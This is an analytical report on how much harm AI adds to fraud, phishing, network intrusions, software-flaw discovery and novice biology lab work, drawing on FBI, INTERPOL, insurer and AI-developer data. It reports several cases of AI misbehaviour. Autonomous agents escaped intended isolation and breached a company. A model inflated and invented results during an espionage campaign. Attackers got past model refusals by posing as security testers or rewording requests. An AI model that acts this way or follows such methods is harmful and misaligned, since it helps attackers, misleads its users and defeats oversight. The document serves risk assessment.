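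However, a sudden disaster is harder to absorb than the same loss spread over years, and it leaves no time to correct a mistake. If fraud rises gradually, banks can change their checks and developers can tighten their safeguards, but only once someone notices the rise. The data are so poor that it could go unnoticed, which seriously weakens the argument for waiting.

The same dollar threshold is harder to apply to cumulative harm than to a single event, which has a definite cost. A cumulative total depends on the period, since $1 billion a year becomes $10 billion over a decade, and on whether analysts count one model or all of them. If a 0.2% increase in cybercrime costs is enough, almost any technology that criminals find useful would meet the threshold. Email and online banking surely add more than $1 billion a year to fraud, but few people would restrict them for that reason, because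 their benefits are also spread over many small uses.

Analysts adding up expected harm can therefore count a dollar lost to fraud the same as a dollar lost in a disaster, but a developer needs different rules for responding to the two. For gradual harm, a percentage increase within one type of crime, as in the GovAI panel proposal, is more useful than a fixed sum. The developer could use it to identify which safeguard needs to change, then compare the losses the change would prevent with the legitimate work it would block.

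## AI in reported fraud and phishing losses

Investigators can count the crimes in which somebody noticed AI, rather than look for its effect in the total cost of cybercrime. The FBI did this for the first time in its *2025 Internet Crime Report*. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports from the public, put total losses for 2025 at $20.877 billion. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%) referred to AI, and those complaints accounted for about $893 million of the losses (4.3%).

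Investment fraud accounted for most of the AI-linked losses, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). In business email compromise, criminals break into or imitate a company's email account, usually to redirect a payment.

| Type of fraud | Total losses | Losses victims linked to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,648 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
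| Business email compromise | $3,046 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Complaints that mentioned AI averaged about $40,000 in losses, twice the average for the rest. The mix of crimes could explain the difference, even if AI doesn't make fraud more lucrative. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-linked losses but only 41% of all losses, and it is unusually expensive for its victims. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* gives 72,984 investment complaints, which works out at nearly $120,000 each.

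### What victims notice and what AI adds

The $893 million is an AI-involved loss. The harm AI added could be smaller or larger.

The harm AI adds could be smaller than the AI-involved loss because many of these frauds would have happened anyway. *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) describes a case from the files of the insurer Coalition in which an employee joined a video call with a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation) of the parent company's chief executive, then sent $190,000 to a bank account in Hong Kong. The whole sum counts as AI-involved loss. But the criminals also invented a law firm and forged a confidentiality agreement, and fraudsters were impersonating executives by email long before deepfakes existed. It is unclear whether the employee would have paid without the video.

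The FBI's count of AI-linked losses may also overstate the harm AI adds to investment fraud, where losses are much larger. Cryptocurrency schemes accounted for $7.2 billion of the 2025 losses, and SecureWorld reports that Southeast Asian gangs that use forced labour run many of them. AI chat tools now let these gangs hold thousands of personal conversations at once. A victim who trusted an AI-written message might also have trusted one written by a forced labourer, yet the FBI would count the full loss as AI-linked if the victim mentioned AI. The count could also include frauds in which AI was only the bait, such as a fake investment in an AI company.

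Victims often cannot tell that a criminal used AI. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know about the fraud. People who still believe in their investment are unlikely to know whether a machine wrote the messages. The FBI acknowledged that its AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

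The $893 million, which SecureWorld calls "a floor, not a ceiling", is a reasonable minimum for losses involving AI if victims rarely report AI where there was none, but it isn't a minimum for the harm AI added. Suppose criminals used AI in half of all investment fraud by value, or about $4.3 billion. If AI had raised the takings of those schemes by 10%, it would have added about $390 million, well below the $632 million that victims linked to AI. If it had raised them by 30%, it would have added about $1 billion, more than the FBI's AI figure for all types of crime combined. Which percentage is closer can't be determined from the complaints.

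The growth in losses doesn't show how much harm AI added either. Total reported losses rose 26% from 2024, an increase of roughly $4.3 billion. Even if AI had caused all of the $893 million, and there had been no such losses the year before, it would explain only about a fifth of the increase. Unnoticed use of AI might explain more of it, but so might a greater willingness to report fraud.

Dollar losses also leave out some of the damage. SecureWorld reports about $13 million in losses from job fraud involving AI, in which impostors use fake voices and video in online interviews. The impostors often want access to the employer's network rather than immediate payment, so the harm may come later and be recorded under another type of crime, or never be reported to the FBI.

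### Claims that AI is behind more than half of cybercrime

On 3 August 2026, INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, announced that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrimes across Africa. The next day, an Infosecurity Magazine headline, *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* (Muncaster, 2026), made a slightly stronger claim by leaving out "reported". The FBI had found AI in 2% of complaints. Most of the gap probably comes from how INTERPOL counted, though African criminals may well use AI differently from those who target Americans.

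INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* draws on replies from 36 of the 49 member countries that were sent a questionnaire. INTERPOL asked about the use of AI in cybercrime cases and offered the answers "frequently", "occasionally", "rarely", "never" and "not sure". Its 55% figure combines the 47% who answered "occasionally" with the 8% who answered "frequently".

The 55% looks like the share of responding countries whose police saw AI at least occasionally, rather than the share of crimes that involved it. The word "occasionally" makes sense as a description of how often police encounter AI, but not of a single crime, and the two percentages match 17 and 3 countries out of 36. Police who found AI in one case in fifty could reasonably have answered "occasionally". If police in every country had found AI that often and given that answer, INTERPOL could have published a figure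 of 100% while AI featured in 2% of cases, the same share as in the FBI's data.

The police may also have had trouble telling whether AI was used. In the same survey, only 22% of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats. Investigators without that knowledge will miss some uses of AI and may suspect it in cases where it wasn't used.

INTERPOL also links AI to a rise in reported losses, from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025. The number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000, so the average loss stayed at about $5,500. Criminals could be using AI to reach more people without taking more from each, but the figures would fit equally well if more victims were coming forward. INTERPOL estimates the true damage in 2025 at $5 billion or more, over ten times the reported amount. If true losses were $5 billion in both years, a rise in the share reported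 from 4% to 10% would produce an increase of this size.

The security company CrowdStrike found 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024 (Palmer, 2026, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*). Taken literally, this counts attacks by groups that use AI, so it can grow without any increase in total attacks. Suppose ten groups each launch ten attacks a year. If two of them use AI in the first year and four in the second, attacks by AI-enabled groups double from 20 to 40, while the total remains at 100.

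An attack can count as AI-enabled even when AI adds little to it, as CrowdStrike's own examples show. CrowdStrike observed the Russian state hacking group Fancy Bear using LameHug, malware that queries a language model while it runs, but found no meaningful gain in effectiveness or sophistication over traditional malware. It also found that attackers mostly used AI to improve methods they already had.

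RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* similarly concludes that AI is "not (yet) fundamentally reinventing cybercrime". It argues that criminals usually change their methods because an old source of income has closed, not because a new technology has appeared. This is a useful corrective to the security industry's marketing, but AI can still add harm without reinventing a crime.

### A phishing experiment with two baselines

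Police and security companies cannot observe what a criminal would have done without AI, and experimenters can only imitate the comparison between crime with and without it. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment on phishing, the use of deceptive messages to make people click a harmful link or hand over access to an account.

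The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers told them only afterwards that the emails were imitation phishing and that they had recorded participants' clicks. A university ethics board had approved the deception. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups.

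| Emails | Personalisation | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adapted to get past filters | Slight | 12% |
| Written by human experts | One email for the whole group | 54% |
| Written by AI | A different email for each person | 54% |
| Written by AI with human corrections | A different email for each person | 56% |

For the AI groups, an automated tool searched the web for each participant's projects, interests and colleagues, and a language model used the results to write an email. The information was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The experts wrote a single invitation to join a research project, which suited everyone in their group because they all studied or worked at universities.

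AI raised the click rate to four and a half times that of ordinary spam, but no higher than that of emails written by a human expert. Both comparisons measure uplift, and the right one depends on who is using the AI. A criminal who would otherwise have sent crude mass emails gains many more clicks, while a skilled fraudster who already writes convincing emails gains none. Analysts therefore need to know which kind of criminal is adopting AI before using either figure to estimate added harm.

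With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could not establish that AI and the experts were equally good, and the true gap could plausibly be as much as 28 percentage points in either direction. The advantage over ordinary spam is unlikely to be due to chance. The extra two percentage points from human corrections are equivalent to about half a participant in a group of this size.

The comparison with experts was also uneven, because only the AI tailored its emails to individuals. An expert who spent time researching each target might have done better than 54%. The absolute click rates may be higher than they would be in real life, because the participants had agreed to receive marketing emails. Before a click leads to a loss, the criminal still has to get into an account or persuade the victim to pay, and then keep the money.

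The 54% result dates from late 2024, when the team mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Heiding and colleagues noted that in studies from the year before, AI had needed human help to match experts. AI had thus improved relative to experts within about a year, and language models have become far more capable since then. The 54% would therefore be a poor estimate of what current models can do.

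The same team tested AI as a defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones, but 18 emails are too few to show that the filter would be usable. Few offices would tolerate a filter that blocked one genuine email in ten, yet such a filter would still have about a 15% chance of raising no false alarms on 18 emails.

### Cheaper attacks and the number of attempts

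AI may add more to phishing losses by lowering attackers' costs than by getting more people to click. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the attacker has many targets. Most of the expense is in building the tool, and each further email costs very little.

Suppose, hypothetically, that one tailored email in 2,000 leads to a $10,000 theft, so each email brings in $5 on average. If an expert's time costs $10 per email, the criminal loses an average of $5 on each and has no reason to send any. If AI writes an equally persuasive email for 10 cents, the criminal makes an average of $4.90 on each. Sending 100,000 of them would produce about 50 thefts and $500,000 in losses.

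All of this added harm comes from extra attempts, which an uplift study would not count. The most likely new victims are small firms and people of modest means, because attacking them was never worth an expert's time.

Some of the 50 victims would have lost money to another fraud anyway, so AI would have added less than the full $500,000. Criminals also need a way to move what they steal. INTERPOL describes gangs recruiting "money mules", people who pass stolen funds through their own bank accounts, often without understanding that this is a crime. If mules are scarce, a gang that deceives ten times as many people can't collect ten times as much. People may also grow warier as convincing fakes become common, which would lower the success rate for everyone who sends them.

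### What insurance claims show

Insurance claims are a better way to look for a rise in attempts than complaints that mention AI. A company claims for a loss whether or not it noticed that AI was used. Its insurer can also calculate a rate of claims because it knows how many policyholders could have claimed, which the FBI cannot do with complaints from the public.

Coalition, which insures businesses against cyberattacks, has more than 100,000 policyholders. Woods reports that their overall rate of claims stayed roughly stable from 2022 through 2025, as chatbots came into general use. But the rate of claims for business email compromise rose 30% in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. Woods uses that term to mean an attacker gaining access to an email inbox, so the category may not exactly match the FBI's.

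A 30% rise in email compromise claims would be hard to see in the overall claims rate, particularly if it came near the end of the year. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) gives Coalition's claims rate for 2025 as 1.54%, with email compromise making up 31% of claims. That is about 15 claims per 1,000 policyholders, of which about 5 were for email compromise. A 30% rise in those would add between one and two claims per 1,000 policyholders and raise the overall rate by about 9%.

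Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) put the average cost of a claim at $116,000, down 19%. The rate of claims would have had to rise by 23% to offset this, but Woods describes it as stable, so the cost of claims per policyholder probably fell in 2025. According to Risk & Insurance, the report credited stronger security and faster responses to incidents.

AI may have added harm even though costs fell, because they might have fallen further without it. AI may also have helped bring them down. The insurer Chubb believes AI has reduced the frequency of claims by improving the detection of attacks, but has also increased the speed and scope of the risks companies face. If both effects are real, they could have roughly cancelled out, leaving Coalition's claims rate stable.

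Other insurers' experience differs from Coalition's. A manager at QBE told S&P Global that the company was "definitely seeing an increase in claims frequency". Insurers have different customers and demand different precautions, so Coalition's figures may not hold for businesses in general. They are even less informative about households. Investment fraud accounts for most of the losses that Americans linked to AI, and it mainly takes people's savings, which would not appear in a business insurer's claims.

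Insurers describe a similar change in methods. Resilience, another cyber insurer, thinks AI's clearest effect on its claims has been to make deception more convincing, according to McDonald Hopkins' *How AI Is rewriting the anatomy of cyber loss*. Resilience has not seen AI create a new type of attack. This is consistent with claims rising in email compromise before other categories.

### EvilTokens and the rise in email compromise

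Woods sees growing evidence that AI has contributed to the rise in email compromise, and cites EvilTokens, a phishing service that criminals sell on the messaging app Telegram. The security company Huntress says it costs about $1,500 plus a $500 maintenance fee. Buyers get the fake messages, the web pages and the software that takes over accounts.

The service tricks people into approving the criminal's login on a genuine Microsoft page. The criminal doesn't need a password, and the usual second security check doesn't stop the attack because the victim completes it. Huntress first noticed the attacks on 19 February 2026. In the 16 days from 2 March, it saw them reach 344 organisations in five countries.

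AI helped the attackers before and after the break-in. It first wrote messages to suit the victim's job, such as an invitation to bid on a construction project. After the break-in, the service could search the victim's inbox and calendar and draft a payment request in the victim's own style. Huntress estimates that this takes minutes, compared with hours for a skilled person. As with the tailored emails in the experiment, AI may help mainly by greatly reducing the labour each attack needs.

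But AI was only part of what made EvilTokens effective. The trick with the genuine login page is older than the service and works without a language model. Hosting the attacks on a reputable cloud platform helped them avoid suspicion. Huntress also credits AI with removing a time limit that used to hinder the trick, but ordinary software can do the step it describes, which is generating a fresh login code when the victim opens the page. Huntress says the individual techniques "aren't new" and thinks the combination makes the service different. It sells protection against such attacks, so it has some interest in presenting them as a turning point.

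The dates are a bigger difficulty. Coalition's claims began to rise in late 2025, but Huntress saw its first EvilTokens alerts in February 2026. WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, also traces the attacks back to at least February. EvilTokens can't explain how the rise began unless criminals had been using it undetected for months, though it may have helped keep claims rising in 2026. Other AI tools could have started the rise, as could better phishing kits without AI or a change in the businesses that Coalition insures.

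AI's contribution to the rise is therefore highly uncertain. If AI caused all of it, 30 of every 130 current email compromise claims, or about 23%, would not have happened without AI. If AI caused half, the share is about 12%. AI may also have had no net effect, or it may have added more than the whole rise if claims would otherwise have fallen.

Americans reported $3.046 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025. If those losses rose in step with Coalition's claims, a 30% increase would come to about $900 million a year, 30 times the $30 million that victims linked to AI. This estimate is crude because it applies one insurer's claims rate to national losses, but it shows how far counting only the losses that victims link to AI could understate the harm AI adds.

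Insurers could narrow the range by recording how each attack happened. If AI is responsible, the rise should be concentrated in attacks made with kits that have AI features, and the time between the break-in and the fraudulent payment request should have shortened. Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026), which draws on claims from more than 110,000 policyholders, begins to do this by separating the stages of an attack that criminals have automated from those they still do by hand.

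Even a reliable estimate of what AI adds to phishing would not show how much of it AI developers could prevent. Heiding and colleagues got around the models' refusals with simple changes to their requests, and the models never refused to research a target. Their tool could also run on open-weight models, which a developer can't monitor. Huntress responded to the EvilTokens attacks by blocking logins from the cloud platform across more than 60,000 customer systems, which works whether a person or an AI wrote the emails. A developer would have a better chance against a service like EvilTokens than against a lone fraudster, if the service used a model the developer hosted. Many similar requests from one operator are easier to recognise than a single request for a polite email about an invoice, and closing that operator's account would disrupt every customer of the service until the operator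 found another model.

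## AI in intrusions and in finding software flaws

Police and insurers rarely see what AI contributed to a fraud. When attackers use a commercial model to break into a computer network, the model's developer can examine their requests and describe AI's role in much more detail. But the developer can't observe what the attackers would have done without the model.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025, concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it, and banned its accounts over the next ten days. It confirmed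 "a handful" of successful intrusions and disclosed the campaign in November.

The operators chose the targets and persuaded Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude then mapped networks, searched for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted through stolen data. People approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attacking and choosing which data to take.

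Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The person's share of the time was only 3% or 4%, so the percentage depends on how one measures the work.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time it saved. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though it was judging the models of 2025.

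The 80% to 90% figure is the share of the work that AI did, which doesn't show how much harm AI added. A well-funded state group could have paid people to do the same work, and this one relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. The group already had a state behind it when its system reached a scale that Anthropic describes as "typically associated with nation-state campaigns".

AI most likely let the group attack more organisations at once. If the group broke into five with Claude, and its staff could have broken into two in the same time without it, AI added three intrusions, even though Claude did most of the work in all five. If the group would otherwise have hired enough people to reach the same targets, AI saved it money but added no intrusions.

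Outside researchers doubted parts of Anthropic's account. CyberScoop quoted Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, who complained that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that the report had no indicators of compromise. Such indicators are traces of an attack, such as the tools and computers used in it, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Investigators usually publish them, as *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains. A consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Others questioned how autonomous the operation had been, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

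Beaumont's point about techniques doesn't establish how much harm AI added, because familiar methods do more damage when a group can use them against more targets. A more serious problem is that outsiders lacked the evidence to check how many intrusions succeeded or how much Claude had done. Anthropic, which also promotes Claude for cyber defence, had some interest in making it look capable.

### AI-assisted intrusions in 2026

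The clearest evidence of what an attacker could do alone comes from *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. AWS found the attacker's plans, notes and code on a publicly accessible server. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network) in over 55 countries. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the campaign and write its tools.

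The firewalls had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against better-protected targets, and the attacker moved on to easier ones. AWS judges that a campaign of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team, so many of the break-ins probably would not have happened without AI. However, simple software can also try common passwords on thousands of devices. AWS gives no figure for losses, but it saw signs that the attacker might have been preparing to use ransomware.

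Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and, unlike the 2025 report, includes indicators of compromise. Anthropic sets out to assess "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". The report describes the speed, scale and depth of each attack but gives no figure for the harm without AI, so readers have to estimate that from its descriptions of the attackers.

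AI probably made the biggest difference to a lone French-speaking hacktivist, because few people could have carried out the whole campaign without help. In spring 2026 the hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, tracking 42 target organisations and getting into at least 14, in some cases through a previously undocumented flaw that Claude helped to exploit. The hacktivist stole records of party members and donors and built a site where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

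It is harder to argue that AI was decisive for attackers who were already capable. A Russian espionage group, which public reporting links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It would almost certainly have spied on Ukrainian officials without AI. But its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and rewrote the malware until they couldn't, so each new detection helped defenders for less time.

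Another set of attackers had suspected ties to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective already known for large data thefts. One of them broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work, including collecting login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Greater speed adds harm if defenders would have interrupted a slower attack, or if criminals use the time they save to attack someone else.

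According to Anthropic, none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. The company thinks cheaper attacks make more targets worth attacking, as with phishing emails. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are. It also banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that figure counts detected rule-breaking, not intrusions.

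Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a case in which criminals seem to have used AI both to find and to exploit a zero-day, a flaw that attackers learn about before the software's maker does. The flaw let someone who already had a password get past the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google inferred that AI was involved from the attackers' script, which had textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score.

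The criminals planned to use the flaw on a large scale, but Google alerted the maker first. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the attackers' errors probably hindered them, so AI may have added no harm in this case. However, the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, which fuzzers often miss. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited fuzzers as a reason to think that language models added little to what attackers could already find, but that argument is weaker for flaws of this kind.

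OpenAI disclosed that its autonomous agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, with no human attacker involved. It had meant to keep the agents in an isolated environment. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Carrier Management (2026), the breach took hours, while a person would probably have needed weeks. The baseline is unusually clear, because nobody would have attempted this break-in without the AI. Screening customers would not have helped, because OpenAI was running the models itself without their usual guardrails.

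A developer acting alone could have prevented only part of the harm in these cases. The firewall attacker already used two AI services and could have relied more on one if the other had closed the attacker's account. The hacktivist used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so an identity check on the account holder would have verified the customer rather than the hacktivist. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, whose safeguards greatly restrict such work. But the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and some may have chosen them because they blocked less.

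### The surge in recorded flaws

Attackers can also get in through flaws in software, and AI has greatly increased the number that people find. The public CVE list gives each known flaw a reference number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A mid-year forecast cited by Trend Micro (2026) had projected about 66,000 for the full year.

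VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to AI-assisted searches. It also finds that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. At that share, the number of exploited flaws would have roughly doubled, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,370 of 97,664.

Direct counts show a smaller increase. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig's *Google* (2026). Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) gives Google's figures for zero-days. Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) reports how fast the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws grew over the past year.

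| Measure | Earlier | 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 in 2025 | 97,664 by 14 November | 103% |
| Exploited flaws, if the share is 1.4% | about 670 | about 1,370 | 103% |
| Exploited flaws per month (Google) | 10.6 | 17.6 | 67% |
| Exploited zero-days per month (Google) | 8 | 11 | 38% |
| Additions to CISA's catalogue | – | – | 37% |

VulnCheck's earlier figures don't fit a steady 1.4% either. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports VulnCheck's count for 2025, when attackers exploited 422 of more than 40,000 new flaws, or about 1%. A rise from 422 to 1,370 exploited flaws would be more than a tripling, which none of the direct counts supports. The 1% and 1.4% shares may not be comparable, because attackers go on exploiting a year's flaws after the year ends. An increase of between a third and two-thirds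 is better supported than a doubling.

Exploitation has probably grown more slowly than discovery because attackers have little use for many of the new flaws. Hinton reports that Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one. Before June, the company averaged about 100 flaws a month. Poireault reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) that attackers had exploited only 1% of the flaws that AI discovered. However, attackers have had less time to exploit the recent discoveries.

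Part of the surge in recorded flaws has nothing to do with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions organisations clearing backlogs of old reports, along with the general growth of software. But high-risk flaws have increased too. Google recorded 350 in August, up 167% from 131 in January. All recorded flaws rose by 113% over the same months.

Even an exact count of exploited flaws would not measure harm. Attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. Without a particular flaw, they might have used a different one or guessed a password.

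### Did AI create the danger or reveal it?

AI didn't create most of these flaws. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security unit, think AI is working through old code and expect the surge to level off once it finishes. Spies or criminals might already have known about some of the flaws, and fixing those makes everyone safer.

Publishing a flaw tells attackers where to look, and anyone who hasn't installed the fix is exposed. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to analyse fixes and announcements than to discover new flaws. Carrier Management quotes an adviser at the security company Recorded Future, who said the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026.

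Greig describes a flaw that an AI research agent found in software made by BeyondTrust. Google saw one group exploit the flaw within four days of its disclosure and five more within a week. The flaw existed before the AI found it, but most of these groups would probably not have exploited it that week without the disclosure.

Whether a discovery like this adds harm depends on how quickly people install the fix. Suppose 10,000 organisations run a program with a hidden flaw. Without AI, there is a 30% chance that criminals will find it and break into 1,000 of them, and otherwise it stays hidden. The expected number of victims is 300.

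With AI, a researcher finds the flaw, the maker publishes a fix, and criminals break into a tenth of the organisations that haven't installed it. AI has reduced the harm if 2,000 organisations are late in installing the fix, which leads to 200 victims, but has increased it if 5,000 are late, which leads to 500.

### Defenders' gains and the delay in fixing flaws

Any estimate of what AI adds to cyber losses has to subtract the losses from attacks it prevents. AI can prevent many attacks when the people who find flaws can also fix them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Anthropic's models to find and fix 271 bugs for one release, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Everyone who updates the browser benefits, including people who know nothing about security.

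Mozilla's searches were part of Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI. Glasswing accounts for little of the surge. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 CVE entries by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Many other researchers and companies also search code with AI.

Unlike Mozilla, someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's software usually has to report it and wait for a fix. In the meantime, an attacker could find and exploit the same flaw, which becomes more likely as attackers gain access to similar models.

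A second delay begins when the fix is ready, because users still have to install it. A company facing hundreds of fixes in a month must decide which to install first. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises looking at whether attackers are using a flaw, how exposed the affected system is and how much the business depends on it. This takes skilled staff, and fake attack code written by AI has made their job harder. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers now often find such code for prominent flaws. The fakes may also waste attackers' time.

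Small organisations will probably gain the least from AI in defence. They benefit from automatic updates, but many have nobody to sort through the other fixes, let alone within 24 hours. Better tools for finding software flaws would not have stopped the firewall attacker, who relied on weak passwords. That attacker also moved on from well-defended targets to easier ones, so some attacks that one organisation avoids will hit another. Adding up the attacks each defender avoids would therefore overstate the total benefit.

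A net figure can hide these differences. If AI saved large companies $3 billion a year and cost small ones $2 billion, it would reduce total losses by $1 billion while leaving small companies worse off. Safeguards can also affect intruders and software makers differently. A ban on searching for flaws would have stopped Mozilla's work without preventing break-ins through weak passwords. Limits on attacking live networks would have obstructed most of the intruders in these cases and far fewer software makers. But they would also hinder security firms that test their clients' networks, and the 2025 espionage group posed as one of these firms.

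## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

Investigators can learn about AI's part in cybercrime from attacks that have already happened. No AI-assisted pandemic is known, so researchers have to measure what AI adds in biology through experiments with harmless materials. The 2023 MIT exercise with Llama 2 had no internet-only group, and its participants only made plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that included an internet-only group and had participants do laboratory work. Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025.

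### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston through universities, social media and community events, and paid them by the hour. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. About 81% were undergraduates and half studied biological sciences, so they had some scientific knowledge even though they were novices in the lab.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of the novices to an internet group and 77 to an AI group. The internet group could use search engines, video sites, scientific papers and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but not post questions, and firewalls blocked their access to language models. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were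 in.

The trial measured the uplift novices got from language models compared with using the internet alone. None of the models had its safety classifiers switched on, so they were freer to help than the versions most customers use. The trial did not measure how much of that help a safeguard would stop.

Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that resembled stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The instructions gave a goal for each task but no procedure, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff trained them only in safety.

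Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main outcome before the trial began, so they couldn't pick a more flattering one afterwards. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. After the sessions ended, the team lowered the pass mark for the virus task because participants had received too little material to reach the original one, but it did so before learning who was in which group. The team counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. They were split almost evenly between the groups.

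### What the novices achieved

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. Active Site gives the success rates for each task in its summary of the trial.

| Task | AI group | Internet group |
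|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell task. The difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. However, the team tested four tasks this way without tightening the standard. If AI had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one P value of 0.025 or lower would still be about 10%.

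Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps within the tasks. For 21 of them, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group. Nobody can reach a late step without completing the earlier ones, so these results amount to far fewer than 21 independent pieces of evidence.

The team also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis it had not planned in advance. The model accounted for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. Using it, the team estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and that the probability that AI helped at all was about 86%.

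### What so wide an interval rules out

If 10% of people can do a task with the internet alone, the interval corresponds to a success rate of 7% to 26% with AI. A fivefold or tenfold improvement is very unlikely, but AI could double the success rate, leave it unchanged or slightly reduce it.

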